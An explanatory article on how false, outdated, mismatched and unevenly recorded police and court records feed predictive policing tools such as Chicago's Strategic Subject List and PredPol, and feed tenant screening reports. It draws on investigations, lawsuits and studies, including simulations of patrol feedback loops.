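# How errors in police and court records shape predictive policing and tenant screening

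## How police and court records become automated decisions

Police departments use software to forecast where crime will happen and who will be involved, and landlords use software to choose among rental applicants. Both kinds of software depend heavily on administrative records, which public bodies create in the course of their work and not for research or prediction. An officer writes up a burglary so that detectives can investigate it, and a court clerk opens an eviction file so that a judge can hear the case. Mistakes and gaps in these records may matter little to the detective or the judge, who can ask questions, but they matter more when a program processes the records in bulk without anyone asking those questions.

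In the United States, 3.7 million households received eviction filings in 2016, about 8 for every 100 renter households, according to *Prevalence and Impact of Evictions* (2021), an article from the federal housing department (HUD). Most landlords use some form of screening technology, and Shelterforce (2025), a housing magazine, puts the upper estimate at 90 percent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, received about 26,700 complaints related to tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors (GAO). About 17,200 of those complaints concerned inaccurate information. People complain when something has gone wrong, so these figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they do show what problems renters run into.

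### From a burglary to a patrol

Predictive policing is the analysis of data to forecast where and when a crime may occur, or who will be involved as offender or victim. Place-based software forecasts where and when police will record crime, while person-based software scores individuals on their risk of committing or suffering violence. Jillian Snider, in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), traces the term to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid seven police agencies to develop models. The hope was that algorithms would find patterns analysts missed and allocate officers more objectively than habit or instinct.

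Some crimes enter police records as reported incidents because a victim or witness told the police, as when someone calls about a burglary. Others, such as a drug sale on a street corner, enter as discovered incidents because officers were there to see them. Many victims never call the police. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) cites a Justice Department estimate, now old, that victims reported less than half of violent crimes and an even smaller share of household property crimes between 2006 and 2010.

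An officer then decides whether the victim's account describes a crime, and which one, and enters it in a database. The department's interests can influence these decisions. In a survey about crime statistics, more than a hundred retired New York police captains and higher-ranking officers described intense pressure to show yearly reductions, which led some commanders to manipulate the numbers. Some precinct commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints.

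If the burglary does make it into the database, forecasting software can use it. PredPol, a company that sold place-based prediction to the Los Angeles police and other departments, said that it used only the type of crime, the location, and the date and time from each report. From thousands of such entries, the software picks out the places with the highest expected crime, and a commander can send a patrol there without knowing who committed the earlier crimes.

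A person-based system needs a name because the software has to attach an arrest to the right individual before it can compute a score. An officer may later consult that score when deciding whom to watch or visit. Police forces also share records with one another, and Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans to greatly increase this sharing between British forces. If a record is later corrected, every copy has to be corrected too.

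### From late rent to a rejected application

HUD divides a formal eviction into five steps. The landlord notifies the tenant, files a case with the court, and attends the proceedings; the court gives its judgment; and officers enforce the judgment by removing the tenant. An eviction filing is the lawsuit that the landlord starts at the second step, and an eviction judgment is the court's ruling on that lawsuit. A filing creates a court record whatever the outcome, so only a judgment for the landlord shows that the landlord won.

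Suppose a tenant in Baltimore pays the rent ten days late. HUD reports that landlords there must file a case as soon as rent is late, so the landlord files one. The tenant then pays, the judge dismisses the case, and the tenant stays in the apartment. The court keeps a file with the date, the address and the names of both parties. The file should also include the disposition, or recorded outcome, which here is a dismissal.

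Private companies compile such files in bulk and resell them. Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, notes that screening companies pay pennies for court records from data brokers. The *Complaint* (2023) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the CFPB quotes the contract under which a TransUnion subsidiary bought eviction records from the data company LexisNexis. The subsidiary accepted all information "AS IS" and agreed not to rely on LexisNexis for its accuracy or completeness.

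When our tenant applies for another apartment, the new landlord orders a tenant screening report, which covers an applicant's credit, criminal and eviction history and often includes a recommendation. The applicant usually pays for it through an application fee. The screening company must work out which court files belong to the applicant, and eviction files contain few unique identifiers. Some companies have used name-only matching, which attaches a record to a person because the names agree, without a second identifier such as a date of birth. Others have run "wildcard" searches on part of a name. The CFPB blamed both practices for complaints about reports containing other people's records, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022), a summary on a law firm's blog. In 2021 the CFPB had taken the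 position that name-only matching is illegal.

Using more data can improve the match between court records and applicants, but it can also make the match harder for applicants to see. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that RentGrow, a Massachusetts screening company, took applicants' past addresses and missing middle names from a LexisNexis database and passed them to its vendors, who used them to link court records to applicants. It also alleges that applicants who asked to see their files did not learn of this source, even when it had supplied the crucial link. Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* cites the CFPB's observation that most screening companies appear to match records automatically and do not regularly review them by hand.

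RentGrow's reports end with a finding that the applicant meets, conditionally meets or does not meet the property manager's criteria. Other companies sell a numerical score. A landlord can still read the underlying records, but Upturn warns that the recommendation can "overshadow" them. People tend to follow a computer's advice, a tendency that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) discusses as automation bias. The dismissal may not help the Baltimore tenant much. The CFPB concluded from applicants' complaints that an eviction record is likely to lead to a denial regardless of its accuracy or the outcome of the case, though a denial rate can't be calculated from complaints.

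### Kinds of record error

Errors can occur at any point along these routes, and the kinds of error differ in who makes them and who could notice them.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | The event never happened, or the named person had no part in it | A New York narcotics squad invents drug charges to meet arrest quotas |
| Missing or outdated outcome | The entry stops at an early stage or gives the wrong ending | A report shows an eviction filing and omits the dismissal that followed |
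| Duplicate | One event appears as several | A report lists six records for an applicant who has two |
| Wrong person | The record is accurate but belongs to somebody else | A report charges an applicant with a stranger's crimes |
| Mislabelled field | A fact sits under the wrong heading | A sum that a landlord merely claimed appears as a "Judgment Amount" |
| Uneven recording | A larger share of events reaches the records in one place or group than in another | Victims report half of burglaries in one district and a quarter in the next |

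The missing dismissal and the mislabelled sum come from the federal case against TransUnion, and the six records come from the case against RentGrow. These are government allegations, not court findings. The US Department of Justice also describes a RentGrow applicant who failed a landlord's criteria because the report listed 15 criminal charges. The applicant objected that none of the records matched. All 15 were then removed from the report, and the rejection was changed to an acceptance.

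Police databases have mislabelled fields too. The Los Angeles police recorded some 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the error came to light only in 2015. By then the department was working with PredPol, but Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the misclassified assaults went into its forecasts.

Case outcomes go out of date partly because a buyer's copy does not change when the court's file does. The clearest example is sealing, in which a court keeps a record but closes it to the public. A company that bought the record before it was sealed still has it. Courts are also partly at fault. HUD cites an analysis of eviction records in 12 states that found between 7 and 47 percent of them incomplete or inaccurate.

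### Skewed data made of true entries

Uneven recording differs from everything else in the table because every single entry may be true. An auditor could check each burglary report against the victim's memory, find no mistake, and still hold a badly distorted picture of where burglaries happen. The distortion lies in what is absent. It follows from simple arithmetic:

recorded events = true events × recording rate

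The recording rate is the share of events of a given type that end up in the records. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, but victims report 50 percent of them in the first and 25 percent in the second, the police will record 50 in the first and 25 in the second. The first district will look twice as dangerous, and software that ranks districts by recorded burglaries will place it above the second.

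Unequal recording rates can also reverse the ranking of two districts. If the second district had 180 burglaries, the police would record 45, and it would still rank below the first, where they recorded 50 out of 100. The second district would need 200 burglaries to rank equally. A low recording rate doesn't distort the ranking if it is the same everywhere. If each district had 100 burglaries and the police recorded 25 percent of them, both would have 25 on record, and the software would correctly treat them alike.

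Recording rates are likely to differ between groups and neighbourhoods. Richardson and colleagues cite survey evidence that groups with less favourable views of their local police are less likely to report crimes they witness. For incidents that police discover themselves, the rate depends on where officers spend their time. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a neighbourhood with average crime that gets extra police attention. Officers register more crime there than elsewhere, and the new records can draw still more officers in a feedback loop.

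Whether late rent leads to a court record can depend on where the tenant lives. HUD notes that high filing fees in Los Angeles discourage landlords from going to court early, whereas Baltimore's rules push them to file at once. Court files also miss informal evictions, in which a landlord forces a tenant out by threats, changed locks or a utility shutoff. A survey of Milwaukee renters suggests that these may be twice as common as formal evictions.

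Disparate impact is a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Advocacy groups told GAO that rejecting every applicant with a criminal or eviction record may do the most harm to Black and Hispanic renters, who are overrepresented in the criminal justice and housing court systems.

### Training data and looked-up facts

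A record can enter a decision as training data, one of many past cases from which a model learns a pattern, or as a fact that somebody looks up about one applicant or suspect. A company might use the Baltimore filing, along with a hundred thousand others, to build a model that predicts which renters will default, and also print it in the tenant's own report. Many screening decisions use only the lookup, as when a landlord rejects every applicant who has an eviction record.

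If one file in a hundred thousand names the wrong tenant, a model trained on those files hardly changes, but the person whose report contains that file may lose an apartment. Skew matters more in training. A model trained on the two districts above will learn that the first is twice as risky, even though every entry in the data is correct. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants and trained it on earlier admissions decisions. The earlier selectors had apparently favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their preferences, which correcting misspelled names in the old files would not have prevented.

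The remedy for a wrong looked-up fact is to find and correct it. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires companies that sell reports on individuals to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and lets people dispute what a report contains. A reseller such as RentGrow, which assembles reports from other companies' databases, has five business days to decide whether it caused the error. If it did, it must correct or delete the item within 20 days; if not, it must forward the dispute to the company that supplied the record. By then, the landlord may well have rented the apartment to someone else. Because the act covers companies that sell reports, it gives a suspect no similar right against a police department's own database.

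When a model's training data is skewed, no individual has an item to dispute, so the people who build or buy the model have to act. They can leave out the worst-affected records, correct for the recording rate and retrain the model, or give up the forecast. PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations to keep officers' discretion out of its predictions. Richardson and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because officers also use discretion in deciding what to investigate and record as a crime, and calls from the public can be biased too. They think it may be impossible to separate good data from bad in a department with a history of misconduct. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who helped found PredPol, has argued that people should work hard to detect and correct biases in police data before rejecting it.

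Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can measure the recording rate without relying on police records. For burglary, researchers can ask residents whether they were burgled and whether they called the police, then divide the recorded count by the reporting rate. In the example, 50 ÷ 0.50 and 25 ÷ 0.25 both give 100, which removes the false difference between the districts. But the survey has to measure each district separately, because a national average would divide both counts by the same number and the first district would still look twice as dangerous as the second. A victim survey can't provide a reporting rate for drug sales, because buyer and seller both have reason to keep quiet.

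## Police records from Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County

A victim survey can help correct for burglaries that nobody reported, but it can't identify arrests that officers invented or stops they had no legal grounds to make. Richardson and colleagues asked whether records of such arrests and stops could have reached predictive software. They identified 13 American jurisdictions, including New York, Philadelphia, Seattle and Ferguson, Missouri, where police had used or developed this software around the time that official investigators or courts found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

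In data mining, "dirty data" means entries that are missing, wrong or inconsistently formatted. Richardson and colleagues widened the term to cover records produced by unlawful or biased policing. Their definition includes arrests in which officers planted evidence, false crime reports from the public, and statistics that a department manipulated for political reasons. It also includes records of unlawful stops. Every field in these records can be accurate, in which case they distort the data only because stops are recorded unevenly.

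Manipulated crime figures and invented drug charges distorted New York's police records in two directions. Commanders wanted low counts of the serious crimes they had to report to the FBI, and an audit the department commissioned confirmed that officers had downgraded some reported crimes. Commanders also wanted high counts of street arrests and summonses, which gave an appearance of control. A model trained on these records could rank some places too low and others too high. In 2015 the department signed a contract with Azavea, the Philadelphia company behind the place-based software HunchLab, and a pilot used the city's historical crime data. Neither the department nor the company has explained how it would handle the falsified entries, according to Richardson and colleagues.

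They concluded that records from the years of misconduct were available to train or inform a predictive system in nine of the 13 jurisdictions, and they couldn't tell in the other four. Their count is slightly inconsistent, because they include Maricopa County among the nine in the main text but list its evidence as "unclear" in the appendix, along with that for Baltimore, Ferguson and Milwaukee. The availability of these records is also weak evidence that the misconduct affected predictions. Miami, for example, is among the 13 because its officers used excessive force with firearms between 2008 and 2011, and it isn't obvious how that would distort the crime data that went into the city's IBM software.

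### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The evidence is strongest in Chicago. In 2017 the Justice Department reported that the city's police had a pattern of using unconstitutional force, disproportionately against Black and Latino residents. Video and other evidence contradicted some officers' written reports, and some of those reports had led to false arrests and convictions. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union studied Chicago police stops from 2012 to 2014 and judged a significant number unlawful.

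During the same years, the department was scoring its residents. The Strategic Subject List, which officers called the "heat list", was a person-based system that the Illinois Institute of Technology developed with the police. It estimated a person's risk of becoming a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work and went through six versions from 2012 on. The fifth version used eight inputs:

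- the number of times the person had been a shooting victim
- the number of times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- age at the latest arrest
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- arrests for violent incidents
- narcotics arrests
- gang affiliation, a label with problems of its own that a later section covers

The sixth version dropped the last two and replaced scores with risk tiers. Scores in the fifth version ran from 1 to 500, and 399,412 people had one in July 2018. The system scored everyone whom the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a nonviolent offense such as speeding. It left out victims with no arrest, including people who had been shot, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested and fingerprinted. Richardson and colleagues report that 56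 percent of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score.

An analysis by Upturn and the New York Times found that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been victims of a crime. That can't be right if only people who had been arrested received a score. A likely explanation is that the public data counted only certain kinds of arrest, so someone arrested for shoplifting would have zeros in every column.

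An arrest counted towards a person's score even if it did not lead to a conviction. A high score could help to put someone in the Custom Notification Program, in which officers visited people to offer social services and warn them about the consequences of further crime. Under a police order, anyone who had received such a visit could face harsher charges if later arrested. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the system may in effect have punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of, and that counting only convictions would have lowered or removed some people's scores.

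Dropping these arrests might not have improved the forecasts. A man's risk of being shot may not depend on whether a prosecutor could prove a charge against him, and the inspector general's staff took no position on whether an arrest alone predicts violence. Their objection is strongest where the score was used to justify a penalty. An unproven arrest would have mattered much less if the score had led only to an offer of help.

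### Robert McDaniel

In mid-2013, two uniformed officers and several other people visited Robert McDaniel, a young Black man, at his home in the Austin neighbourhood on Chicago's West Side. His record consisted of arrests for marijuana offences and street gambling, according to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021), and Knight Science Journalism mentions a single minor conviction. The visitors told McDaniel that he was more likely than 99.9 percent of Chicagoans to shoot someone or be shot. A social worker offered to help him find a job, and the police said they would be watching him.

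Someone with no violent record could rank so high because the first version of the model did not directly use the subject's own history of violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the model's only two inputs in detail. The first was the number of later homicide victims whom the police had arrested with the subject. The second was the number of links one step further out, through someone whom the police had arrested with the subject and, separately, with a later victim. Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

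The commander who visited McDaniel knew that McDaniel's best friend had been killed. If the police had ever arrested the two together, that death would have raised McDaniel's score. But arrest records capture such links only where officers make arrests, so even accurate records can give a skewed picture of who knows whom. Officers mostly discover marijuana use and dice games themselves, so two friends who smoke together in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood are more likely to acquire a link than two who do so in a quiet suburb.

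McDaniel told The Verge that officers then began hanging around the shop where he worked. They had its safe opened, found a small amount of marijuana, and charged him with possession. Neighbours took the attention as a sign that he was an informer, and a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. It was the first of the two shootings in the title of Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*. McDaniel believes that the list caused the violence it predicted. The Verge could not confirm the shooting from police documents, and the department declined to comment, so the evidence is mainly his own testimony. The possession charge also shows that a visit prompted by a score can lead to an arrest, and the fifth version of the model counted narcotics arrests.

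Other people on the list were in obvious danger. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* reports that Shaquon Thomas, a 19-year-old rapper, had a score above 500 on an earlier scale when he was shot dead in May 2015. Police attributed the killing to a gang feud. Neither his case nor McDaniel's is enough to show whether the model worked.

### RAND's evaluation of the 2013 pilot

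Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied what happened to the 426 people whom the police put on the first list in March 2013. The plan was to include the 20 highest scorers in each police district, plus everyone with the maximum score. But headquarters staff adjusted the list by hand and left off some high scorers, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

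The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history, police contact and risk score, a technique called propensity score matching. The weighted group was statistically equivalent to 273 people. Listed people still had a higher average risk score, 269 compared with 209, so the researchers also adjusted for that difference. They followed both groups for a year.

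| Outcome within a year | Likelihood for listed people (1 = same as comparison group) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for homicide | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Arrest for any offence | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| At least one police contact card | 1.48 | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the list had no effect. By that measure, the list made no detectable difference to who got shot or killed. It also did not reduce homicides across the city. The monthly number of homicides fell after the launch, but the researchers tested false start dates in their model and found that the decline had begun months earlier.

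People on the list had more contact with officers, who fill out a contact card after a street stop. They were also nearly three times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate is based on only nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Arrest for a shooting was also one of several outcomes tested, which makes a chance result more likely. The department told the researchers that when a shooting happened, officers looked through the list for suspects, which would explain extra arrests without any extra shootings. The dates are too incomplete to confirm this, because the police data gave a date for the shooting in only five of the nine cases. One of those five shootings happened before the list existed.

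If officers did use the list this way, the accuracy of later versions is harder to judge. The model's developers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people in a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. Some of that involvement may have been arrests, some of which may have happened because detectives checked the list first. Homicide deaths are a better test because being on the list doesn't affect whether a person is recorded as dead. Of the 405 people killed in the city during the pilot year, three were among the 426 on the list. Although the listed people's death rate was 233 times that of the average Chicagoan, it was only 0.7 percent.

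The pilot may also have failed because the police did little with the list. The researchers observed 48 presentations by commanders at crime strategy meetings, and more than two-thirds never mentioned the list. Headquarters gave almost no instructions beyond contacting the people on it. Bryan reported in *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that the police responded that the study used outdated information. This objection was fair, because the department was already on version five when the evaluation of version one came out. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five, so there was no evidence that the newer ones worked better.

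### How the Chicago programme ended

By the time the Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed the system, any officer could look up the scores, not just district commanders. From March 2015 the police mentioned scores in arrest reports, and a score could help qualify someone for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. Senior police staff were wrong to say that no outside agency had access. The county sheriff had a data-sharing agreement, prosecutors sometimes received records containing scores, and daily emails to the mayor's office sometimes noted whether a shooting victim or offender had one.

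Many of these readers didn't know what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3 percent were confirmed members.

The police also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person who had stayed out of trouble kept the old score and a person first arrested in 2017 had none. The inspector general's staff found records with no age at latest arrest, records of criminal activity after the person's death, and records showing more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected only a small percentage of people, but a missing age could matter a great deal to a person affected because younger people received higher scores.

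The department shut the system down on 1 November 2019. Federal funding had run out, and as of August the department still had not received the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so it could not have run the system on its own. Custom notifications continued, with referrals from other sources. According to Richardson and colleagues, the department said it might use data to predict shootings again, and in 2017 it had already hired the University of Chicago Crime Lab to develop further predictive strategies.

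### New Orleans

In New Orleans, federal investigators documented excessive force and unlawful stops, searches and arrests between 2005 and 2011. Officers sometimes fabricated evidence against transgender residents. They also used an old law against "crimes against nature". People convicted under it made up about 40 percent of the local sex offender registry, and four-fifths of them were Black. The police also failed to properly investigate violence against women. Their records therefore probably overcounted "crimes against nature" and undercounted violence against women.

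In 2012 New Orleans began using software from the data-mining company Palantir, free of charge and without the knowledge of the public or some key officials. The software mapped social networks to find people at high risk of committing or suffering violence. Presentation slides by two city officials list its sources, including police reports, calls from the public, jail phone calls, social media and field interview cards. Officers use these cards to record encounters, even when they make no arrest. Federal investigators had criticised the police department's policies for encouraging officers to collect such information without good reason. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the records before the software used them. The city ended the arrangement in 2018 after a public backlash.

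This makes it very likely that some tainted records entered the system, but it doesn't show how they affected it. Richardson and colleagues point out that city documents described the people involved in violent or gang crime as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the same group the police had disproportionately targeted. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible. One is that the description was partly true. Few murders go unrecorded, so a profile of murder victims should depend much less on police habits than a profile drawn from interview cards.

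### Maricopa County

Misconduct by the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, is among the best documented in the 13 jurisdictions, but the office has the weakest connection to any predictive system. In 2013 a federal court found that deputies had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers, and it noted irregularities and omissions in the office's records. In 2016 a court held several members of the office in contempt for deliberately violating the earlier order. Annual reviews by Arizona State University found that racial disparities in stops and arrests continued.

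Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the sheriff used predictive software. They looked instead at four cities in the county, and the trail was faint in each:

- Glendale ran a pilot in 2012 with its own crime data, four years before it officially began sharing records with the sheriff.
- Mesa signed a three-year contract with PredPol in 2016 and also used AZ Link, a regional platform that contained the sheriff's records. Nobody has confirmed that those records reached PredPol.
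- Tempe received a federal grant in 2014 for a pilot whose data sources are unknown.
- Peoria had used HunchLab since 2015, but no public document described the data involved.

Even if Mesa did pass on the sheriff's records, PredPol excluded traffic citations, so it would not have used some of the records that the biased stops produced. But excluding records could not make up for crimes that were never reported. The Justice Department wrote in 2011 that the sheriff's practices had built a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes. If a Latino family did not report a burglary for this reason, it would be missing from the data.

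### From overlap to effect

Richardson and colleagues showed that police misconduct and predictive policing overlapped in time and place. They didn't run the software, so they couldn't measure whether the misconduct changed any forecasts. The headline of the university's 2019 press release, *Predictive policing is tainted by 'dirty data,' study finds*, is stronger than the research supports. In the release, Jason Schultz, one of the three researchers, speaks more carefully of a "substantial risk" that such data could corrupt the systems.

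Vendors mainly reply that they leave out the worst records. Azavea said that HunchLab used no arrests, gang labels or criminal histories, and that for minor disorder offences it relied on calls from the public, which it considered free of enforcement bias. This fairly answers some of the evidence, since official investigators mostly criticised stops, searches and arrests. It doesn't apply to Chicago's list, which could only score people who had been arrested.

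Calls from the public have problems too. Richardson and colleagues cite a New York study of lower-income communities of colour with large influxes of white residents. Complaints about minor disorder rose more sharply there than elsewhere, and they were three times as likely to end in a summons or arrest. That suggests the number of calls depends partly on who lives nearby and what bothers them. Still, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treated racial bias in calls to the police as an open question in a review.

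In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a place-based program, on real arrest data, an experiment the next section describes. A similar test of Chicago's list would need the algorithm, its input records, and the court outcome of each arrest. Researchers could compute everyone's score twice, once with all arrests and once without those that ended in dismissal or acquittal or that came from officers with proven misconduct. If the same people stayed at the top, the excluded arrests would have made little difference to whom the police visited. If the order changed, researchers could use hospital records of gunshot wounds, rather than police records, to check which version had better identified the people who were later shot.

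## Drug arrests in Oakland and the feedback loop

Lum and Isaac could run PredPol's algorithm because the company's founders had published it in a statistics journal. They also needed a map of crime that did not come from the police. Victim surveys can't supply one for drug offences, but public health researchers ask people whether they use drugs. *To predict and serve?* therefore compares police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where the city's drug users live.

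To make the estimate, Lum and Isaac combined answers to the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. This gave them an expected number of drug users for each square of a grid laid over the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, and the squares with more users were mostly those with more people.

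By contrast, the drug arrests in the 2010 police records were concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. If the survey-based estimate is even roughly right, police recorded a far larger share of drug crime in some parts of the city than in others.

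### Crimes as earthquakes with aftershocks

PredPol's founders adapted a model of earthquakes. A quake makes further quakes nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary seems to do the same for burglaries. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a police district into squares of 150 by 150 metres and calculate for each one:

expected crime rate = background rate + remaining aftershock risk from each past crime

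The background rate reflects how much crime the police have recorded in the square over the past 365 days. Each recorded crime adds an aftershock risk of θω × e^(−ωt), where t is the number of days since the crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.3 and ω were 0.1, a burglary would add 0.03 expected crimes a day at first and half as much a week later.

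The program has to infer which crimes were aftershocks. It starts with guessed values for the model's parameters and uses them to calculate, for each crime, the probability that it was part of the background and the probability that each earlier crime set it off. It then uses those probabilities to improve the values, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. In the Los Angeles trial, the program did this at 4 a.m. every day and then marked the 20 highest-scoring squares in each police division for patrol.

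The formula has no term for race or income, but every term in it comes from recorded crimes. The comparison with earthquakes fails here because police officers are not everywhere. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), citing an earlier critic, notes that seismographs are everywhere, so they pick up an earthquake wherever it happens.

### The simulated patrols

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the Oakland records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. It mostly flagged places that police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. Low-income households would also have experienced a disproportionate share of targeted policing.

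This part of the study shows an algorithm reproducing a skew that was already in the police data. It doesn't show feedback, because it assumes that extra patrols don't change what the police record. The researchers don't blame PredPol in particular, and they expect that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the same data.

They then assumed that patrols would find more crime, so whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the number of crimes observed there that day by 20 percent and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the flagged squares relative to the rest of the city over the year. The 20 percent was an assumption, not a measurement of what Oakland's officers would have found, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not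 its size.

This was a simulation. Oakland never deployed PredPol, although it came close. According to Motherboard, Tim Birch, the police department's head of research and planning, persuaded the mayor to set aside $150,000 for the software in January 2015. Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, worried that it could subject certain neighbourhoods to disproportionate scrutiny and erode public trust. Birch came to agree and withdrew the request in April, a year and a half before Lum and Isaac published their study.

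### Was drug crime a fair test?

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company did not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, made a similar objection in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race*, calling the study hypothetical because PredPol used neither drug crimes nor arrests and Oakland did not use PredPol. He did not defend predictive policing in general, and he thought critics should worry more about Chicago's heat list, which did use arrests.

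MacDonald comes close to conceding the study's finding about drug crimes when giving a reason for leaving them out. It is unclear whether the finding also applies to burglary or car theft. Isaac and Lum replied in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that they had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an outside comparison, which is harder to find for property and violent crime. They argued that police records of any crime reflect police strategy and relations between police and residents as well as actual offending. That is plausible, but a 200-fold gap in drug arrests doesn't show how large the distortion is for burglary.

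The researchers' article refers to arrests, but this was a simplification, according to *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a page by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where both worked on the study. They used a version of Oakland's crime reports, which included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest. This makes the data more like PredPol's usual input, but the problem of discretion remains, because officers can discover a drug offence and write it up without arresting anyone.

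Isaac and Lum also doubted that forecasts of drug crime would stay hypothetical. A federal forecasting contest with more than $1.2 million in prizes had included drug offences in its "street crime" category, and a team led by PredPol's co-founder George Mohler was among the winners. In his dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco's police.

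The Markup (2021) found stronger evidence by analysing millions of PredPol forecasts that the company had left exposed on the web. The software had made nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said that PredPol told agencies not to include offences without a clear victim, but that they made their own decisions. Ferguson was therefore right about the company's policy, but not about all of its customers, who could ignore the advice to exclude drug crime.

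Another objection is that the survey-based map of drug use places users at their homes, while the police record drug crimes where they find them. HRDAG answered that about 65 percent of the Oakland incidents involved possession rather than sale, and cited research suggesting that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs.

Police on patrol rarely see someone using drugs in a living room, but they can easily see a street market, and such markets may cluster on a few corners. Some of the gap between the two maps could therefore reflect where drug crime is visible. Visible drug crime would have to be extremely concentrated to explain all of a 200-fold difference, but the study can't rule out that visibility explains much of it.

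The researchers' better reply was that the simulation with added crimes doesn't depend on the map. If patrols find extra crime wherever the software sends them, even data that starts out representative will become unrepresentative.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out this argument mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They imagine one officer covering two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for every past crime record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

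The officer therefore visits A with probability p, which is A's share of past records, and visits B with probability 1 − p. Each visit adds a record with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate. This assumption is generous to the police, since it means the officer treats both districts alike and discovers crime at its true rate.

Suppose that both districts have a crime rate of 10 percent but that the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B. On a given day, the probability of a new record from A is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the probability of one from B is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. New records arrive in the same 60/40 ratio as the old ones. After the next record, A will have 61 out of 101 with probability 0.6, or 60 out of 101 with probability 0.4. Its expected share is:

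(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) ÷ 101 = 60.6 ÷ 101 = 0.6

The same holds for any p and any number of records N:

(p × (Np + 1) + (1 − p) × Np) ÷ (N + 1) = p

The expected share stays at 60 percent however long the officer keeps patrolling. More data doesn't correct the initial error, because the officer collects it in the same proportions as the old data.

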